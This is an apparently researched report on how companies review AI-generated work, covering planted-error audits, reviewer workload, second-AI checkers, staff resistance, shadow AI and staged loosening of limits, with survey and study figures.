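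The policy scholar Ben Green has criticised laws that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these laws require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look safe. In his view, an agency should have to show that the oversight works before it uses the system. By the same reasoning, a company would need to test its reviewers before counting their approval as a safeguard.

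There are two good replies. First, review also settles who is responsible. If the controller must release the quarterly report, she has a reason to ask how the AI produced it, and investors and regulators know whom to question, even if she doesn't find every error. But she can be responsible without approving each item, for example by answering for the error rate of the whole process.

Second, companies can improve review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, and a company can influence all three. Green's objection is therefore strongest against a rule that requires a reviewer but does not address her workload, tools or results.

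### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Planted errors | Good as a way to measure reviewers, thin on whether they keep staff alert |
| Caps on reviewer load | No established limit |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Some tests, mostly in medicine, with mixed results |
| Sources shown beside the output | Sensible in theory, with little direct testing |
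| A second AI as checker | Several tests, though often without counting false alarms |

A company can plant known mistakes in the AI's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose it plants 20 wrong replies among the drafts Mara reviews in a month and she catches 16, or 80%. If she also corrected 40 real errors, there were probably about 50, so about ten reached customers. The company couldn't have estimated the number she missed from her correction rate alone.

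With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and Mara's true catch rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The estimate is also too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. The company should therefore plant copies of mistakes its AI has made, and have software remove any that Mara misses before the replies go out.

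Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors get a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse it to judge performance. The KPMG partner recommends using data on reviewers to support rather than punish them.

**Limits on reviewer workload.** *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says researchers still have to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee. A company could find its own limit by planting errors in the AI's work and reducing each reviewer's load until reviewers catch an acceptable share of them.

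A cap by itself doesn't help Mara catch more errors. If she checks a random 50 of the 500 replies carefully, she catches about 0.8 of the day's ten errors, because the other 450 go out unread. If she skims all 500, she catches about 1.5. The cap helps if the company hires more reviewers, if it can pick out the riskiest replies for her, or if skimming 500 replies tires her so much that she stops reading.

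Better sorting can also reduce the load. IDC recommends grouping related alerts into one incident and keeping prominent warnings for real exceptions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. In simulations, a rule that took account of all the waiting questions cut costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when an agent should ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it can't show whether fewer questions would lead to better answers.

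Mara would record her own view before seeing the AI's. The HBS AI Institute recommends a similar approach, but the evidence is mixed. The pathologists had made initial estimates, and still changed 38 judgements from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both improved their diagnoses, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

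Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with GPT-4's help. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but didn't improve accuracy overall.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer also uses up much of the time that AI saves, so it suits a few important decisions, such as loan refusals. The loan officer can note her reasons before she sees the score. Even if she then changes her mind, the bank has a record that she considered the case herself.

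IDC advises companies to put the original documents next to what the AI produced. If this cut the average time Mara needs to find an error from five minutes to 30 seconds, she would catch 81% of errors at 500 replies a day, the same share she would catch at 50 replies a day with the five-minute average. This is only a calculation, and a real test would be needed to show how much time the documents save.

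An explanation written by the AI is different from a source. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more when the AI explained itself, but this too is only an association. Mitchell and colleagues add that people can assume an answer is accurate just because it has citations. A link in a board paper should therefore lead to the exact line of the accounts, and the reviewer has to open it.

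**A second AI as checker.** *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested leading models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Combining systems helps because they miss different errors, although earlier research shows that their mistakes overlap more than they would by chance.

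The checker also needs information that the first AI didn't have or ignored. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before they failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A checker for Mara's replies should therefore read the customer's order and the refund policy as well as the draft.

Litvak didn't count false alarms, which determine how much work is left for people. Suppose the second AI flags 71% of the errors in Mara's 500 replies and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. She would have about 32 replies to check, with 13 minutes for each, and would catch about 6.6 of the ten errors instead of 1.5. If the AI wrongly flagged 30% of the correct replies, she would have more than 150 to check and would catch about 3 errors.

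The second AI won't find everything that a person would. In all seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed, he had deleted information from a paper. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents in three laboratory experiments and caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the lower-level agents' errors. But the agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Mara could leave the amounts and dates to the second AI and check for herself whether the reply answers the customer's complaint.

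## Do limits on AI use slow its adoption or help it?

Limits can do either, depending on what they require of staff. People use AI more where their employer openly encourages it, but requiring a colleague to review every output can use up the time that AI saves. Strict rules may also lead staff to use AI tools the company doesn't know about. However, people seem more willing to rely on AI when they can change what it produces.

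Adoption can mean that staff use AI or that the company gains something from it. A call centre where staff open the assistant each morning but ignore its suggestions has adopted AI only in the first sense.

### Do staff use AI more when the employer encourages it?

The best data come from a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accounting and customer support. The table shows how many respondents had used an AI chatbot at work, comparing those of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation.

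| What the employer did | Share of workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the things below | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot | 57% |
| Offered training | 69% |
| Encouraged staff to use chatbots | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Encouragement from employers, which costs almost nothing, was associated with more AI use than training or a company chatbot was. Daily use was 7% where the employer did nothing, 18% where it only encouraged use, and 28% where it also provided training and a chatbot.

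Workers reported smaller gains in time and quality when their employer offered training or a chatbot without encouraging them to use the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that such programmes aim to prevent misuse rather than to raise productivity. Trained staff were also more likely to have new tasks in AI ethics and compliance. If a company introduces its AI rules with a compliance course and never tells staff that it wants them to use the tool, they may use it carefully but rarely.

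Bans have become rare. About 43% of the workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and 6% said it banned them. Bans persisted in jobs that involve sensitive data or require high accuracy, such as financial advice and legal work.

An employer can encourage staff to use AI without giving them clear rules, such as which client data they may paste into it. In the Macabacus poll of finance and professional services staff, most respondents used AI every week, although few worked at a company with all four of the checks the poll covered. Staff therefore don't seem to wait for rules before using AI.

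A newer Nordic survey supports the same conclusion as the Danish one. Kantar Media questioned more than 3,000 office workers in Denmark, Finland and Sweden for Solita, a consultancy that sells AI projects. According to Realtid's *Danmark kör om Sverige i AI-racet*, 87% of daily AI users said their employer had a positive attitude to AI, compared with 34% of people who had never tried it. But the question was about attitude, and a company that is enthusiastic about AI can still have vague rules.

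### What the correlations cannot show

Encouragement may lead staff to use AI, but managers may also buy licences and write guidelines after their teams have started using it. A well-run company may both attract curious staff and write good policies. Keen users are also more likely to remember an encouraging email from their manager.

Humlum and Vestergaard tested some of these explanations. Their results held when they accounted for each firm's age, size and productivity, and when they used colleagues' descriptions of the employer instead of the worker's own. Otherwise similar firms also chose quite different policies. Humlum and Vestergaard still call the comparison descriptive because it can't rule out unrecorded differences, such as an unusually energetic manager.

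A randomized trial would settle whether limits slow or help adoption, but none from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared AI use between teams with strict limits and teams with loose ones. There also doesn't seem to be a good before-and-after study of a company that changed its limits.

The closest experiments did not test action limits or release limits. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large US retailer the same AI tool and varied only the rules for working with it. They found that pairs who had to use the AI together under a set protocol wrote worse documents than people who used it as they liked. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. The protocol told people how to work, whereas an action limit or a release limit leaves them free to choose their method, so the result is stronger evidence against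 micromanagement than against limits.

*The impact of GenAI guidance strategies on employee AI acceptance* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on a field experiment in marketing, concludes that companies should cut procedural friction if they want staff to adopt AI. Chen recommends turning AI suggestions into reusable pieces of script and checking compliance within the system, so that staff don't have to judge each suggestion. Applied to a call centre, this would mean the software blocks refunds above 50 euros and employees never have to look up the rule.

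An older experiment suggests that permission and training matter more than persuasion. In a survey from late 2023, Humlum and Vestergaard told randomly chosen Danish workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. The workers came to expect larger savings but were no more likely to start using it, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum teaches. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard report that only about 23% of workers who already believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. The main barriers workers named were employer restrictions and a need for training. However, people don't always know or admit why they avoid a tool, and employers restricted chatbots more often in 2023 than they do now.

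### When checking uses up the time saved

The most detailed recent evidence on review comes from *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026 by Anthropic, which sells AI. The company's economists held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use its Claude models, then sorted about 300 uses of AI by how much value the companies saw in them.

Inc. Russia reports that AI led to more work getting done or to better work in 55% of the uses. In 19%, the company had seen no tangible benefit so far. Checking the output cancelled the time saved in 5% of all uses, or about 15. In another 6%, a different step in the process held up the work, and in 8% the effect was unclear.

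The interviewees mentioned these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| The amount of AI output that people have to check | 49 |
| Resistance from staff | 43 |
| Expert review and testing | 42 |
| Sceptical customers | 13 |
| Regulation | 4 |

Two of the three most common obstacles are forms of checking, but checking rarely cancelled the whole gain, so most companies seem able to bear it. The counts show how often a problem came up, not how large its effect was. Regulation hardly came up, so companies probably chose to do most of the checking themselves and could change it.

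The 5% is probably too low for companies in general. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks that* points out that the report covers only organisations that kept using Claude. A company that gave up because checking took too long would not be among the 58. The estimates of value also come mostly from interviews rather than company accounts, and Anthropic benefits if its customers look successful.

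One of the companies had hoped AI would let it hire 90% fewer claims processors than planned. But its staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking each claim, although two were supposed to be enough. At ten minutes per claim, one person can check six an hour instead of 30, so the company needs five times as many people.

The staff may have been right. If a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error, as in the earlier examples, she catches about a third of the errors in two minutes and about 86% in ten. With the costs from the board-paper example, two minutes of checking would be right if the AI got about 1.3% of claims wrong, and ten minutes if it got about 6% wrong. The company could have settled the argument by measuring the AI's error rate.

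Anthropic's own staff have the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything the agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their working week. Output per person still rose, and employees have started building tools that show them what the agents are doing.

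An approval step also makes the AI wait. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The wait matters little when an agent is drafting an internal note, but a customer waiting for a refund will notice it.

### Why staff resist

Some of the slow checking may have had little to do with accuracy. Another account of the interviews, Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, describes a company, possibly the same one, that wanted expert reviewers to double their output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards. Inc. Russia mentions an organisation that stopped using an AI agent because employees objected.

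Companies often need their experts to set up an AI system, and experts are reluctant to build their own replacement. In Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), one interviewee compared it to digging one's own grave. Staff also fear surveillance. One department head checks each morning how much everyone got done per hour, and an executive spoke of a "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate.

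TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026) reports that 98% of the employer reviews on Glassdoor in which claims adjusters mentioned AI were negative, the highest share of any occupation in the analysis. People with a grievance are more likely to write such reviews, so the figure can't be generalized to all adjusters.

These worries have some basis. Only two of the 58 companies in Anthropic's report said that automation had eliminated a role and cost someone a job, but five pushed out staff who refused to use AI, and about two thirds hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that employment at Danish firms that began using AI in 2023 had fallen 11% behind its earlier path by late 2025, relative to firms that hadn't. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than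 100 full-time staff, which hired less rather than dismissing people. In the Danish survey of 2023, however, only 10% of workers named fear of replacement as a reason not to use ChatGPT. They were deciding whether to use a chatbot themselves, which is less threatening than having a manager automate their work.

An employee who is worried about AI can use a review rule to slow it down while appearing responsible. To a manager, this looks the same as careful review that protects customers from errors. Planting errors in the AI's work can help managers tell the two apart. If staff who spend ten minutes on each claim catch many more of these errors than staff who spend two, the extra time has some benefit.

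### Do tight rules drive staff to unapproved tools?

Shadow AI, the use of AI tools an employer has not approved, is common according to surveys, but most of them come from companies with something to sell. In an October 2025 survey for Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative, 71% of UK employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% said they did so every week. In a 2024 survey for Software AG, a business-software company, 46% of office workers said they would not give up their own AI tools even if their employer banned them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, which sells AI advice, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In that survey, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

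All three surveys are more than a year old, and AI use has spread since. People's answers about whether they break rules are also unreliable, because some will deny it and others don't know the rules.

The surveys don't show that strict rules cause shadow AI, because none of them compares strict employers with lenient ones. The reasons people gave Microsoft for using unapproved tools only partly support the idea. About 28% said their company offered no approved tool, which an employer can fix. A larger group, 41%, said they were used to the tools from their private lives, which a looser policy wouldn't change.

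Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, partly funded by research centres at the University of Chicago, is more independent. It found that 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used one. Some of these employers allowed chatbots, so not all of this use was shadow AI.

Employees can hide the time AI saves them without hiding that they use it. According to Qubit, one manager in Anthropic's report complained that employees used the ten hours a week AI saved them to walk their dogs, but those employees may have been using an approved tool. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. Employees may be unwilling to admit to breaks even in a survey, so these figures could understate how much saved time goes to them.

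An access limit is more likely to backfire if it leaves staff with a tool that can't do the job. If a call centre's AI assistant can't see a customer's earlier payments, an employee who needs them to explain a charge may copy them into a chatbot on her phone. That is worse for the customer than letting the assistant see them.

### Does control make people more willing to rely on AI?

The strongest evidence on this question comes from experiments, although they tested volunteers rather than employees. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

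Only about a third of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to ten points. The group that could adjust forecasts predicted more accurately because more of them used the model, which was better at the task than most people.

In the second study, about 70% of people chose the model whether they could move its forecasts by ten, five or only two points. Fewer than half chose it when they couldn't change the forecasts at all. People seemed to want some say in the result, and didn't much mind how little it was. In the third study, participants who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again later.

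Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test with online participants and mostly confirmed the earlier result, though they had some trouble reproducing it. People were also more willing to use an algorithm when they could choose its type, but not when they could choose the data it used. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) also found that letting people change the output made them more willing to use an algorithm, while influence over the input did little. If this holds at work, a call centre would gain more acceptance by letting employees edit the AI's replies than by asking them which customer records it should read.

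For an internal forecast, the company could let the analyst change the AI's figure by up to 2%. In the earlier delivery example, the analyst's own forecast was 8% too low and the AI's was 4% too low. With the cap, she could have gone only 2% below the AI's figure, so her forecast would have been about 6% too low. The cap would also have restricted her if she had been right, so it makes sense only where the AI has the better record.

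Giving people control over AI doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Alibaba's customer service workers could edit or ignore every suggestion, but they used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The experiments also involved statistical forecasts, whose errors are easy to picture as a few points too high or too low. A language model can make up a refund policy, and being able to edit the reply won't help an employee who doesn't realise the policy is made up. A clerk who can only approve or reject a payment also has less control than the people in these studies.

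### High use with little value

In May 2026, 45% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work, according to Finance.ua's *ИИ уже используют в 80% профессий, но есть важная проблема*. Such figures don't measure how much employers benefited. At Danish workplaces that offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 93% of workers had used a chatbot, but only 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

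Some of the saved time goes into supervision. Checking AI's work or making sure its use followed the rules made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on users' earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Employers may still have gained, since a company can serve more customers with the same staff at the same pay.

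A limit can reduce the value of AI without reducing how much people use it. If a call-centre assistant may only suggest replies, every employee can use it all day, but the centre can't answer customers at night when no staff are working. Similarly, if finance staff must approve all 1,000 invoices in a month, the AI reads every invoice but the clerks spend as long on them as before.

Removing the limits isn't enough to produce value. The companies in Anthropic's report that gained most usually also changed how they worked, for example by making one person responsible for a whole process. Handing out licences alone rarely achieved much, according to Under30CEO.

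### Would loosening limits in stages help?

A company could begin by having staff edit AI's suggestions and record their corrections. On tasks where staff correct little, it could then replace approval of every output with sample checks. Staff would have the most control when they know the tool least, and the company would stop paying for checks that find nothing. In Dietvorst's third study, people who could adjust the model at first were more willing to use it afterwards, which offers some support for this approach.

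There is less evidence from real workplaces. In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic found that the number of actions its coding agent, Claude Code, took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to about 20 within six months. But the model improved and the tasks changed during that time, so the figures can't show that a gradual approach works better than a quick one. Utah, in its prescription pilots, and GovTech, with its coding agents, also loosened limits in stages, mainly for safety. Neither has published a comparison with a similar group that started with loose rules.

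The claims example shows a weakness of staging. The employees whose corrections decide whether review can end may lose their work if it does, so they have a reason to keep finding fault. A company can reduce this conflict by saying at the start what reviewers will do once review ends. Among the firms in Anthropic's interviews, those that did best moved people to work that AI still does poorly, such as dealing with clients.

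The first stage also shouldn't last longer than necessary, or staff will go back to their private chatbots. It can be short for common tasks. A call centre that answers 150 questions a day about delivery times could take just two days to complete the roughly 300 error-free audits that show an error rate of 1% or less, but it should spread them over a few weeks to include a holiday or a strike at the carrier.

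A company with many teams could test a looser limit on AI use by applying it to half of them, chosen at random. It could compare how often staff in each group use the AI, how long each case takes and how many errors reach customers. After three months, it could extend the looser limit to the other teams or withdraw it.
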